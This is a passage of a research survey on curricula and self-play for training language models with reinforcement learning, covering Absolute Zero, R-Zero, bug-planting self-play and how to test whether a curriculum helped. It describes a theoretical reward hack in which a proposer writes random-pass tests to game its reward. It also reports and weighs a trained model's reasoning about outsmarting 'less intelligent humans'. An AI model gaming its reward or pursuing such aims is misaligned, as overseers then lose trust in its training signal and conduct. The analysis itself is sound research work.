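| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 0.6522 ± 0.0022 |
| Staged, best version in band 4 | 0.6591 ± 0.0077 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in band 5 | 0.6405 ± 0.0053 |

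Staying in the medium band was no better than using no selection, which counts against the idea that a teacher should simply maximise learnability, at least for this model and dataset. The staged curriculum beat the medium band in all three runs, by 1.0 to 2.1 points. For the first three rows, Li and colleagues report the highest test score reached during training, but they chose the band 4 version without looking at test scores. This difference favours the other methods, so selective reporting probably doesn't explain the staged curriculum's lead.

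It is less clear that the harder band itself caused the improvement. The staged model had also trained on easier bands and was reset to its best version after each stage. It trained on fewer problems, because the researchers set 640 aside. The fixed easy-to-hard order came within 0.7 points of the staged model on average, and the difference was below 0.4 points in two of the three runs.

The cause of the drop in band 5 is also unclear. In two of the three runs, continuing to train in band 4 past the best version lowered accuracy on band 4 test problems by 9 and 12 points within 100 updates. Longer training might therefore explain much of the decline after the move to band 5. Continuing a run in band 4 for the same number of updates and scoring it on the main test would help separate the effect of longer training from that of the move.

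### How quickly difficulty labels go out of date

Li and colleagues also followed 1,495 problems through a standard GRPO run, using 32 answers per problem at each of 14 points. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Of the 270 problems that began in the medium band, only 56, or 21 percent, were in it at the end. Another 104 problems had entered from outside, bringing the band's final total to 160. For more than half of the 1,495 problems, the highest and lowest measured pass rates differed by at least 0.25.

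Some of this movement is measurement error. With 32 answers, a measured pass rate near 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Over 14 measurements, the highest and lowest would differ by about 0.3 even if the true rate never changed. The apparent reversals are also sensitive to noise. When the researchers counted only changes of at least 0.125, 53 percent of problems reversed direction at some point, but only 5 percent did when the minimum was 0.25. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise in the average.

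The problems' order of difficulty changed less than their pass rates. The rank correlation between difficulty at the start and at the end was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the fixed easy-to-hard curriculum, the 500 problems scheduled for after step 5,500 had an average pass rate of 0.40 when the researchers made the schedule and 0.56 when the model reached them. They were easier than planned but still came in roughly the right order, which may be why this curriculum did well.

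Labels set before training are therefore much better for sorting problems than for finding those that will later have a pass rate near one half. *Where Groups Split* (2026) makes the related point that a pass rate determines the current chance of a uniform group but poorly predicts how that chance will change.

### Setting up a run

Leaving out problems the model always solves is a sensible first step, since a fixed selection captured much of the benefit in Koyluoglu's experiments. The evidence for a narrow band is weaker. Besides the GSM8K result, Koyluoglu found that the bins helped most in configurations where each step mixed several levels of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.88 across the ten configurations. A broad range that gradually shifts towards harder problems fits both findings. The learning rate needs retuning for any range, because Fatemi found that the larger updates from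 selected problems can make training unstable at the usual settings. Trials that compare an ordered curriculum with random sampling should also retune it.

How often to refresh the selected problems depends partly on the size of the collection. Foster and colleagues filled half of each batch from a stored set of learnable problems, as Rutherford and colleagues had done with mazes. The model overfitted when they replaced the set every 5, 10 or 50 steps, and generalised only when they replaced it at every step. Mazes come in millions of varieties, while GSM8K has fewer than 8,000 training problems, so a language model can soon memorise a small set. The program can store pass rates for longer than one step, provided the problems keep changing.

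The right number of answers per problem depends on the pass rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 answers at a pass rate of 0.5 to give 95 percent of the average update of a very large group, and 69 answers at 0.05. But larger groups do not reduce the average number of answers needed to get a rare success. At a pass rate of 0.01, 64 answers yield 0.62 mixed groups on average when spread over eight problems and 0.47 when all are for one problem. Large groups make more sense when the collection has few hard problems and each one matters. The best split of answers across problems also depends on the selection method. In Koyluoglu's experiments, uniform sampling and the bins did best with opposite configurations, so it is better to choose the selection method first.

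Eight wrong answers are not enough reason to drop a problem for good, since a model that solves it 5 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 66 percent of the time. Practice varies, as Koyluoglu describes. MobileRL, a method for training agents that operate phones, uses a task less often after two rounds of complete failure and later removes it. A study of search agents kept such questions, and about 20 percent of its questions went from uniform to mixed groups of results during training. Occasional retests are a reasonable compromise if each unsolved problem is retested several times in a run. If the model still never solves a problem, it needs other help, such as the opening of a solution, as in POPE, or easier variants that it writes for itself.

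## Language models that write their own practice problems

A fixed collection of problems teaches a model less as it improves, so researchers have built loops in which a language model writes problems as the *proposer* and attempts them as the *solver*. The loop resembles asymmetric self-play, except that Alice proved each goal possible by reaching it. A language model can write a problem that has no answer, or one whose answer it doesn't know, so the loop needs another way to check its problems. Most of these loops start with few or no human-written problems, unlike LADDER, which had a model write variants of given integrals.

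### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use short Python programs, because a computer can run them to find the right answer. Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Suppose the program returns the largest number in a list minus the smallest:

| Kind of problem | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
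| Deduction | The program and the input [3, 8, 5] | The output, 5 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 5 | Any input that gives 5, such as [0, 5] |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

One model plays both roles, and training repeats these steps:

1. For deduction and abduction, the model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program with an input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
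2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a banned module or gives different outputs in two runs.
3. The model attempts each valid problem eight times, which gives an estimate of the pass rate p.
4. The proposer's reward is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise. Badly formatted or invalid proposals incur a penalty.
5. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the model trains on both roles together.

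The store of problems began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and people wrote the instructions for proposing problems.

### R-Zero

Python cannot check a maths question written in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own majority vote instead. They start with two copies of the same model and train them in turn:

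1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the program measures the share of answers, a, that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, minus a penalty if many questions in the batch have similar wording.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and records the most common answer as the correct one.
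3. The solver trains for 15 steps on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the recorded answer.

The two proposer rewards favour different problems. In this table, the R-Zero column treats the share of matching answers as the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Absolute Zero, exact pass rate | Absolute Zero, average over eight attempts | R-Zero, exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.2 |
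| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Absolute Zero gives the proposer a higher reward the more often the solver fails, unless all eight attempts fail, in which case the reward is 0. If the solver's pass rate is p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^8, so the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. This is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26, which is in the moderately hard range that worked best in the staged curriculum on GSM8K.

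### How much the models improved

Each study also trained a solver on problems from a proposer that had received no training in proposing. This separates the benefit of practising on self-written problems from the benefit of learning to write better ones. The Absolute Zero scores average code and maths tests, and the R-Zero scores average seven maths tests:

| Method and starting model | Before | Solver training only | Both roles trained |
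|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

Training the proposer accounts for about two thirds of the gain in the four-billion-parameter model, a third in the eight-billion one and a fifth in Absolute Zero. (Huang and colleagues report a gain of 6.49 points for the smaller model in their summary, but the scores in their main results table give 7.4.)

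A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in code improved more with Absolute Zero, from 40.2 to 50.4. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them. But that model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, with which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8, so the lead depends on the choice of starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the score from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-written problems raised it to 20.5.

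R-Zero also did almost as well as training on human-labelled problems. On the same seven tests, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 50.6 after training on human-labelled problems and 51.0 after training on a mixture of those and problems it wrote itself. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labelled problems worked best, scoring 2.35 points higher than training on the labelled problems alone.

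The improvement did not last. In a separate set of measurements, the four-billion-parameter model's score rose to 49.1 over three rounds of R-Zero and fell to 46.5 in the fourth, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. On tests resembling its practice problems, the smallest model in Absolute Zero, with three billion parameters, seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while larger ones kept improving. But scores do not always fall within a few rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that practised on questions about generated images scored 50.7 percent at first, 54.1 after three rounds and 56.6 after five.

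### Planting bugs and repairing them

Software projects offer richer material than short programs, and their tests can check a repair. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one 32-billion-parameter model to plant bugs and to fix them:

1. The model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks something by removing code or undoing an old change.
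2. It weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the bug.
3. A program checks that the original tests passed before the change and that some fail after it. It also checks that every changed file contributes to the failure.
4. In its other role, the model sees the broken project and the parts of the tests that went missing, and tries to write a repair. The program erases the project's history so that the model can't look up the original code, and it restores the test files before scoring.
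5. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the model to fix.

The reward for writing a bug is −1 if the bug is invalid, −0.8 if the model always or never repairs it, and 1 − 1.8p otherwise, where p is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed. The reward therefore falls from 0.82 at p = 0.1 to 0.1 at p = 0.5 and −0.62 at p = 0.9.

Over 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Wei and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the margin of error on such comparisons is considerable.

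Their further tests suggest that the instructions for planting bugs mattered more than the difficulty reward. When they simply asked for bugs, the model made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned less. Asking the model to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and having it also reverse some old changes worked best. Giving every valid bug the same reward did almost as well as basing the reward on pass rates. Wei and colleagues think this is because a single noisy number carries too little information about what makes a bug hard. A model trained only to repair bugs stored from earlier runs did worse, so generating new bugs still helped.

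Liang, Huang and colleagues (*SWE-growth*, 2026) found that the method can leave a weaker model with little to learn from. The model tried to repair each of 63 planted bugs four times. It failed every time on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3, so 79 percent of the bugs produced no update under GRPO. Their version of Wei and colleagues' method raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 27.7 to only 29.1 percent on SWE-bench Pro. They used a different model and only 101 source issues, so this result does not contradict the larger gains.

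The remedy is to have a second, stronger model also try to fix the bugs. If the student fails all four attempts and the stronger model succeeds at least twice, the student imitates the successful repairs. The student then tries again, and reinforcement learning uses the bugs that the student now fixes only some of the time and still handles worse than the stronger model. The model that plants bugs earns a reward when its bug is useful for either imitation or reinforcement learning.

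This raised the score to 31.7 percent, compared with 29.9 when the stronger model's repairs were available without the same selection. Imitating the stronger model on over 6,500 existing problems reached 30.8 percent, which is within the noise of the new method's score. Liang and colleagues measured this noise by repeating the tests, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. But on TerminalBench, a separate test of command-line tasks, imitation lowered the score from 11.0 to 9.8 percent, while the new method raised it to 17.2. The new method gives up part of the original aim, because the student now depends on a stronger model.

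### Wrong answers that reinforce themselves

A majority vote measures how consistent the solver is, which can differ from how often it is right. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 18, and the solver's ten answers are 12 six times, 15 three times and 18 once. The agreement is 0.6, so R-Zero gives the proposer a reward of 0.8, before any repetition penalty. The question passes the filter, and the program records 12 as correct. Training then makes 12 more common and 18 rarer. If eight of the next ten answers are 12, the agreement rises from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the solver has become less accurate.

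Huang and colleagues checked the recorded answers against those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they treated as always correct. The share that matched fell from 79 percent in the first round to 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The questions had become harder, which probably explains part of the fall. The first-round solver answered 59 percent of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47 percent of the third round's.

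Wrong labels only partly explain the decline in performance. In another check, with Google's Gemini judging the labels, the smallest model started to get worse when 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49 percent were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-written material also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases.

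R-Zero did worse when one model both wrote and solved the problems. In the first round, 63 percent of the single model's labels were correct, against 71 percent with two models, and its performance peaked in that round. Absolute Zero also uses one model, but Python supplies the answers, so an overconfident solver cannot change them.

Ambiguous questions are another problem. The answer to "In how many ways can three children share six sweets?" is 28 if the sweets are identical and 729 if they are all different. If half the solver's answers are 28 and half are 729, R-Zero gives the question the highest possible reward and keeps it for training. Its filter removes questions where the answers are widely scattered, but not those with two reasonable readings. The filter still helps, because without it the average score fell from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning tests and from 49.1 to 47.4 on maths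 tests.

Even a program that checks answers can let through problems that no skill can solve. Wei and colleagues describe a test that passes or fails at random with a chosen probability, which would give the proposer its ideal pass rate whatever the solver did. Banning random programs would not be enough, because a test could compute an arbitrary-looking result from the text of the repair. The strategy is theoretical, and they did not observe it in training.

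*Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the rule for admitting problems from the reward for solving them. With a strict admission rule, training stayed stable under every reward tested, including one that rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself. Without a strict rule, no reward prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, giving the proposer access to true answers sped up the collapse, because clean problems let the solver settle faster on consistent wrong answers. These results fit the small effect of difficulty rewards in Absolute Zero and in the software experiments. They also suggest that improving the proposer can backfire if the solver's reward is unreliable.

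Some newer methods change the proposer's reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This could expose an error that one version makes consistently, but it could also favour ambiguous questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is, but not whether a problem would teach it the intended skill, which in that paper is using visual tools.

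If the solver's answers agree more often while its accuracy on a fixed test stays flat or falls, its errors may be reinforcing themselves. Checking a sample of recorded answers in every round can reveal the cause.

### Problems that only look different

A proposer can also keep the pass rate at its target by varying a single feature of the problems. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication. As the solver improves, the proposer adds digits, so the problems remain difficult but the solver practises only long multiplication.

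R-Zero's repetition penalty helps, as removing it lowered the maths average from 49.1 to 45.8, but it compares only the wording of questions within one batch. A question about a train that covers 120 kilometres in two hours and one about a pump that moves 120 litres in two minutes share few words but need the same division. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "Diversity Illusion" and notes that the same questions can also return in later rounds without penalty.

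*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise finds that the proposer's problems stop changing in substance early in training, and that standard measures of word variety don't detect this. The paper's remedy, withholding random parts of the proposer's vocabulary, improved an eight-billion-parameter solver by 4.4 points on average. Sorting a sample of problems by the reasoning they need and comparing the mixture between rounds is a better check than counting different words.

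Zhao and colleagues tried to make Absolute Zero's problems more varied by rewarding programs whose text differed from earlier ones and problems with unusual inputs or outputs, but neither reward made a significant difference. Showing the proposer earlier problems and asking for something different worked better. Removing those examples lowered the overall score from 46.8 to 43.8. The researchers also tried to increase difficulty by requiring new programs to use old ones, but the model often met the requirement by calling an old program and returning its result unchanged.

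### Using material from outside the loop

Real documents and code can supply variety that a model might not produce by itself. Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on large collections of such material and limiting how far the proposer moves from its original instructions. They cite SPICE, which draws its problems from a collection of documents, and report that it improved general reasoning more than methods without such a source.

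A small sample of realistic problems can also help. Unit tests can confirm that a planted bug breaks a program, but not that a programmer would make that mistake. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) rewards the proposer for bugs that resemble a reference set and mixes the reference bugs into the solver's practice. The average repair rate was 7.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play. The gain was 11 points on bugs from language models but only 3.4 on bugs that came from people.

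Where specialised software can calculate answers, it can replace the majority vote. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses an optimisation program this way for problems such as finding the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints. Without expert-labelled training data, its model performed about as well as leading methods that used such data. Software can't calculate answers to most open-ended questions, and a correct answer still doesn't show that the problem was worth practising.

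### A troubling passage in Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues also reported worrying reasoning from the Llama-3.1-8B version of their model. At training step 132, while designing a deduction problem, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment", report several instances of such reasoning, and conclude that these loops need oversight.

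The passage is weak evidence of a hostile goal. The instructions asked for a difficult puzzle for a test subject, and the proposer received more reward when the solver usually failed. The model may therefore have been restating its assignment in exaggerated terms. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the model wrote such things before training, so we can't tell whether self-play made them more likely. But the automatic checks covered only the format of the response and the program it contained. If the problem was valid and had a suitable pass rate, training would have reinforced the whole response, including the troubling reasoning.

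## Testing whether a curriculum helped

Many of the gains described so far come from comparisons that changed several things at once. LADDER, for instance, gave the model easier integrals but also far more problems to practise on. To find out what a curriculum contributed, a researcher has to separate the effects of which tasks the agent practises, how often it practises each one, and in what order.

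### A fair comparison

Suppose an agent gets 900 practice attempts and then takes a test of new, hard problems. A researcher trains it in four ways (the numbers are invented):

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Order | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0 | 0 | 900 | random | 5% |
| Uniform sampling | 300 | 300 | 300 | random | 40% |
| Curriculum, shuffled | 200 | 300 | 400 | random | 44% |
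| Curriculum | 200 | 300 | 400 | easy first | 45% |

Including easier problems adds 35 points, changing the share of each kind of problem adds 4, and putting the problems in order adds 1. Someone who ran only the first and last versions would attribute all 40 points to the order. If a teacher picks the tasks during training, the researcher can still produce the third row by recording every task it picked and training a new agent on the same list in random order.

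Some recent studies have this kind of control. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) fine-tunes language models on the same maths data with the same objective and budget, and changes only the order of the data. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) trains with reinforcement learning on maths problems and varies only how they are sampled. It also tests versions of its method with one component removed.

The curriculum and the baseline should use the same total compute, including the teacher's. If a teacher tests every candidate problem eight times before choosing, the baseline should get extra training that uses as much compute as those tests. Matching the number of updates is not enough when one method trains on problems that need longer answers, because each update then takes more compute.

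Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because training order can affect reliability more than the best score. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trains a language model to design neural networks. Random order matched the curriculum's best score at most steps, but its results varied more from one pass through the data to the next, and after one pass none of its 15 designs worked.

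The final test should include new problems, some as hard as those practised and some harder. It should measure success within many attempts as well as on a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves every problem 10 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 10 percent and a pass@256 of nearly 100 percent. A model that always solves 30 percent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 30 percent on both. Training can move a model from the first pattern towards the second, and a researcher who measures only pass@1 would see the improvement but miss the drop in pass@256.

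### Giving the baseline the same number of tries

A curriculum has many settings, and trying them all makes it more likely that one will do well by chance. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, examined this in image classification, where a network learns from labelled pictures. They tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set over time, each with easy images first, with hard images first and in random order, and trained three networks for every combination.

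Many of these combinations of schedule and order beat the average of 540 ordinary training runs. But if single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the luckiest of 180 three-run averages will be about 1.6 points too high. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group's average as a second baseline. No schedule or order significantly beat it.

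Showing easy images first did help when training was cut from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352. In the shortest runs, a growing training set with images added in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with fewer images. Easy-first training also helped by a large margin when 20 to 80 percent of the labels were scrambled. At two of these noise levels, the best schedules left out the mislabelled images, so the gain there came from the choice of data and had little to do with order.

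### Reordering arithmetic and logic problems

The most direct test of order for language models comes from Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They generated three kinds of problem whose difficulty they could set exactly:

- In arithmetic chains, each sentence relates a new person's quantity to an earlier one. "Ann has 12 apples, 5 more than Ben. Ben has 3 fewer than Cara. How many does Cara have?" takes two steps. Models trained on 1 to 5 steps and took tests of up to 18.
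- In sums, the model adds up everyone's items. Training used 2 to 10 numbers and testing went up to 19.
- In knights-and-knaves puzzles, some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the model has to work out which are which. Training used 3 to 6 characters and testing went up to 10.

They trained six models, from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, with five schedules. One drew uniformly from all the training levels. Two went through the levels one at a time, either from easiest to hardest or from hardest to easiest. The last two began with only the easiest or only the hardest level and gradually added the others. For a given kind of problem and training method, every schedule used the same number of updates.

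No schedule consistently beat uniform sampling. This was true for reinforcement learning and for imitation of worked solutions, and the length of the models' answers hardly changed with the schedule either. Here are the results of GRPO training on the longest problems, in percent correct:

| Test | Model | Untrained | Uniform | One level at a time, upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
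| | Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Sums of 16–19 numbers | Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training made a large difference, but the two schedules were never more than 2 points apart. The test had 128 problems per level, so each chain score averages over 1,024 problems and each sum score over 512. Each score therefore has a sampling error of roughly 1 to 2 points, and the experiment could have missed an effect of that size. The published error bars come from resampling the test problems, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

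The upward schedule also repeated its last phase, so for chains the hardest training level took up a third of the practice instead of a fifth. The easy-to-hard order and the extra practice on hard problems together still gave no clear advantage, although one could have cancelled out the other.

Mordig and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their problems lack the ambiguity and noise of real text. Results might differ with larger models, other budgets or other learning rates. They compared accuracy at the end of training, so a curriculum could still have made learning faster. All five schedules were fixed in advance, and one that adapts to the model might do better. The schedules had the same number of updates but used different amounts of compute, because harder problems have longer prompts. The models gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next word, so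 the study didn't measure success within many attempts.

### Forward and reverse orders in code generation

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, found that the schedule can make some difference. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B Base on generated programming problems, with three runs of 40,000 steps for each schedule. Their tests included 454 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and they measured pass@1 and pass@10.

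With the easy-to-hard schedule, the model learned quickly and did well on easier test problems, but tended to do worse on harder ones. A reverse schedule, from medium to easier problems, gave more balanced results and higher scores on medium test problems, with limited gains on hard ones. Sancaktar and colleagues had expected this, because a model's answers become less varied during training. Starting with easy problems may use up that variety before the model reaches problems that need it.

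But the medium-first schedule never used the hardest practice problems, and its easier ones came from a different band. Adding up the published sampling weights shows how far the mixtures differed:

| Schedule | Easy | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 34% | 0% | 38% | 28% |
| Hard to easy | 28% | 0% | 38% | 34% |
| Medium to easier | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Only the first two rows come close to isolating the effect of order. Learning was slightly slower with the hard-first schedule than with the medium-first one and varied much more between runs, probably because early progress depended on a few lucky successes. The benefits that Sancaktar and colleagues report for reversing the order come mainly from the medium-first version, which they say still needs a proper comparison with training on medium problems alone. In a separate experiment, training only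 on medium problems did at least as well as training only on easy ones. The difficulty labels came from a much larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, so a "medium" problem may have been hard for the model being trained.

Another of their experiments had a better control. A language model wrote easy and medium versions of 1,012 hard problems, so each hard problem had its own chain of related problems. The comparison set had the same spread of difficulty, but its problems were unrelated. With an easy-to-hard schedule, the related chains helped the model being trained solve more of the medium and hard practice problems. Scores on separate tests improved only modestly with sharp transitions between levels, and less consistently with gradual transitions or uniform sampling.

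Variety had a clearer effect. The researchers compared training on 20,000 problems of one kind with training on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds, such as writing a program or predicting its output. The mixture did better on maths tests. On LiveCodeBench it scored slightly lower at pass@1 but higher at pass@10, so the ranking depended on how many attempts were allowed.

### Solving problems the base model could not

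Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make a stronger claim. They report that a curriculum can teach a model to solve problems that were out of its reach, while ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes it find solutions more often that it could already produce. Their method runs three rounds of the following steps:

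1. The model answers each training problem up to 256 times with each of three random seeds. The program sorts the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer took. One group contains problems that 256 attempts did not solve.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The program picks a range of difficulty, and the model trains on it with GRPO.

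Across five models and three maths tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the untrained models, but with ordinary reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5. The decline could be much larger in individual cases. On MATH500, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's pass@1 from 9.2 to 12.4 percent but cut its pass@256 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent.

The untrained models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each, counting a problem once for every model that failed it. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, which left 350 unsolved.

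These results are good evidence that the whole method increased success within 256 attempts, but weak evidence that the curriculum was responsible. The ordinary training runs weren't given solutions from the stronger model, and Cai and colleagues did not test uniform sampling with those solutions. They also don't report matching total compute, although sorting the roughly 1,950 training problems could alone take up to 1.5 million answers per round.

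The difficulty ranges did not follow an easy-to-hard order either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with only the unsolved problems and ended with the full range. Qwen3-8B trained on the same range in all three rounds, and ordinary training gave a higher pass@256 on two of its three tests.

Chance can also affect which problems count as "beyond the base model". A model that solves a problem 0.5 percent of the time will fail all 256 attempts about 28 percent of the time, so some of the "unsolved" problems may be ones it can occasionally solve. A model can also get a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that has narrowed the answer to 50 candidates and guesses among them will almost certainly hit the right one within 256 attempts. Checking the reasoning behind rare successes would help separate discoveries from guesses.

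The pass@1 results are less reliable because two of the paper's tables give different values. For Qwen2.5-7B after the curriculum, one table gives a pass@1 of 63.9 percent on MATH500, while the other gives 46.1 percent and lists 63.9 percent as the score for two attempts. The pass@256 figures are the same in both tables.

### Curricula against random levels in games

Random sampling is often a strong baseline in games too. Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, compared it with several teachers in four environments, and tuned each teacher separately for each environment. Three teachers ran in all four: Prioritized Level Replay, a learning-progress teacher, and Sampling for Learnability, the method of Rutherford and colleagues. Of these 12 combinations, four ended above random sampling, three of them in a single environment:

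- On Procgen's games, only Prioritized Level Replay beat random sampling overall. Random sampling was the only method to earn anything in one of the games, Dodgeball.
- In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, about 90 percent of the tasks were impossible. An agent with random tasks did barely better than one that acted at random, while all three teachers helped. Sampling for Learnability clearly beat learning progress.
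- In NetHack, a long and unpredictable dungeon game, learning progress and learnability sped up early training but led to lower final scores. Prioritized Level Replay made little difference.
- In Neural MMO, a world with 128 agents, no teacher did noticeably better than random sampling.

In the last two games, the teachers controlled settings that may hardly affect difficulty. They chose the starting seed in NetHack, but two attempts from the same seed can diverge within a few steps. In Neural MMO they chose the map, which may matter less than what the other agents do. These results are evidence against choosing seeds and maps in such games, but they don't show whether a teacher that varied goals or opponents would help. Neural MMO agents trained on a hand-made sequence of harder goals did better on several measures than agents trained with the standard survival reward, but the two groups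 differed in reward as well as curriculum.

### When the results really conflict

Mordig et al. and Cai et al. reach conclusions that seem to conflict, but they tested different things. Mordig et al. changed the schedule and kept the same problems, while Cai et al. added solutions from a stronger model and repeated testing. Both results could occur even if the order of the curriculum had no benefit.

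Other disagreements arise because researchers measure at different points in training. A curriculum can save time without raising the final score. Showing easy images first helped in short training runs but made no difference in long ones. In NetHack, an early gain later became a loss. Mordig and colleagues measured performance at the end of training, so their result doesn't rule out faster learning at the start.

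Mordig and colleagues' results conflict with those of an earlier experiment by Motwani and colleagues on linked word problems. Both groups trained small models with GRPO on arithmetic chains, but training on an even mixture of lengths did badly in the earlier experiment and worked as well as ordered training for several models in the later one. This makes it more likely that the earlier mixture run went wrong, though linked word problems may also be harder to learn from a mixture. Running each schedule several times on both kinds of problem would settle the question.

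The code-generation study also conflicts with the reasoning study, but less sharply. Sancaktar and colleagues found that starting with hard problems makes results vary between runs, which a study without repeated runs could not have detected.

### Does order matter most when success is rare?

Much of this evidence could be reconciled if order matters when the agent starts with almost no success on the target task, because it then has nothing to learn from. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, describing curricula as an indirect form of exploration that leads the agent to rewards it would rarely find by itself.

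The explanation fails in its simple form. Llama 3.2 1B solved none of the sums with 16 to 19 numbers before training, yet it reached 53 percent with uniform sampling and 52 percent with the ordered schedule. It didn't need the problems in order because it could already solve many of them. Sums of 2 to 6 numbers made up five of the nine training levels, and it got 59 percent of those right before training.

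A better predictor of how much a curriculum helps is how often uniform sampling gives the agent a task it can currently learn from. In the ten-step corridor, ordering the starting positions cut the number of tries from about 68 to 20. Under the same assumptions, a 100-step corridor takes about 5,200 tries with uniform sampling and 200 with ordered practice. The advantage of ordering grows from about 3 times to 26 times because only about one random start in 100 in the longer corridor is next to the part the agent has mastered.

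Several earlier results fit this version. Uniform sampling failed in Crafter and for the robot arm with the key, where few tasks were solvable. In the ATLAS experiments, it caught up with the curricula once most tasks were solvable.

However, none of those experiments included a shuffled version of the curriculum, so they show the value of choosing tasks within reach but don't isolate the effect of order. The two are hard to separate because the tasks within reach change as the agent improves. A teacher that keeps choosing them therefore produces an order even if nobody planned one. An experiment could test order separately by using a mixture in which very few tasks are learnable at first, then training one agent on the teacher's list of tasks in the original order and another on the same list shuffled.

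### Checklist for a claimed gain

1. Did the baseline sample uniformly from the same tasks? If it trained only on the target, the gain may come from adding easier tasks.
2. Did both sides get the same hints, worked solutions and rewards?
3. Was there a run with the same tasks, in the same amounts, in shuffled order? Without one, a claim about order is unproven.
4. Does the compute include the teacher's tests, discarded answers and generated problems?
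5. Did the baseline get as much tuning as the curriculum, and as many chances to produce a lucky result?
6. How many training runs are there per method, and is the gain larger than the spread between them? Error bars from resampling test problems do not answer this.
7. Did anyone choose the reported checkpoint by its test score? A separate set of problems should decide when to stop.
8. Does the gain hold on new problems, including harder ones, and both early and late in training?
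9. For a language model, does it hold at pass@1 and at a large k? If the claim is that the model can solve new problems, did someone check the reasoning as well as the final answers?
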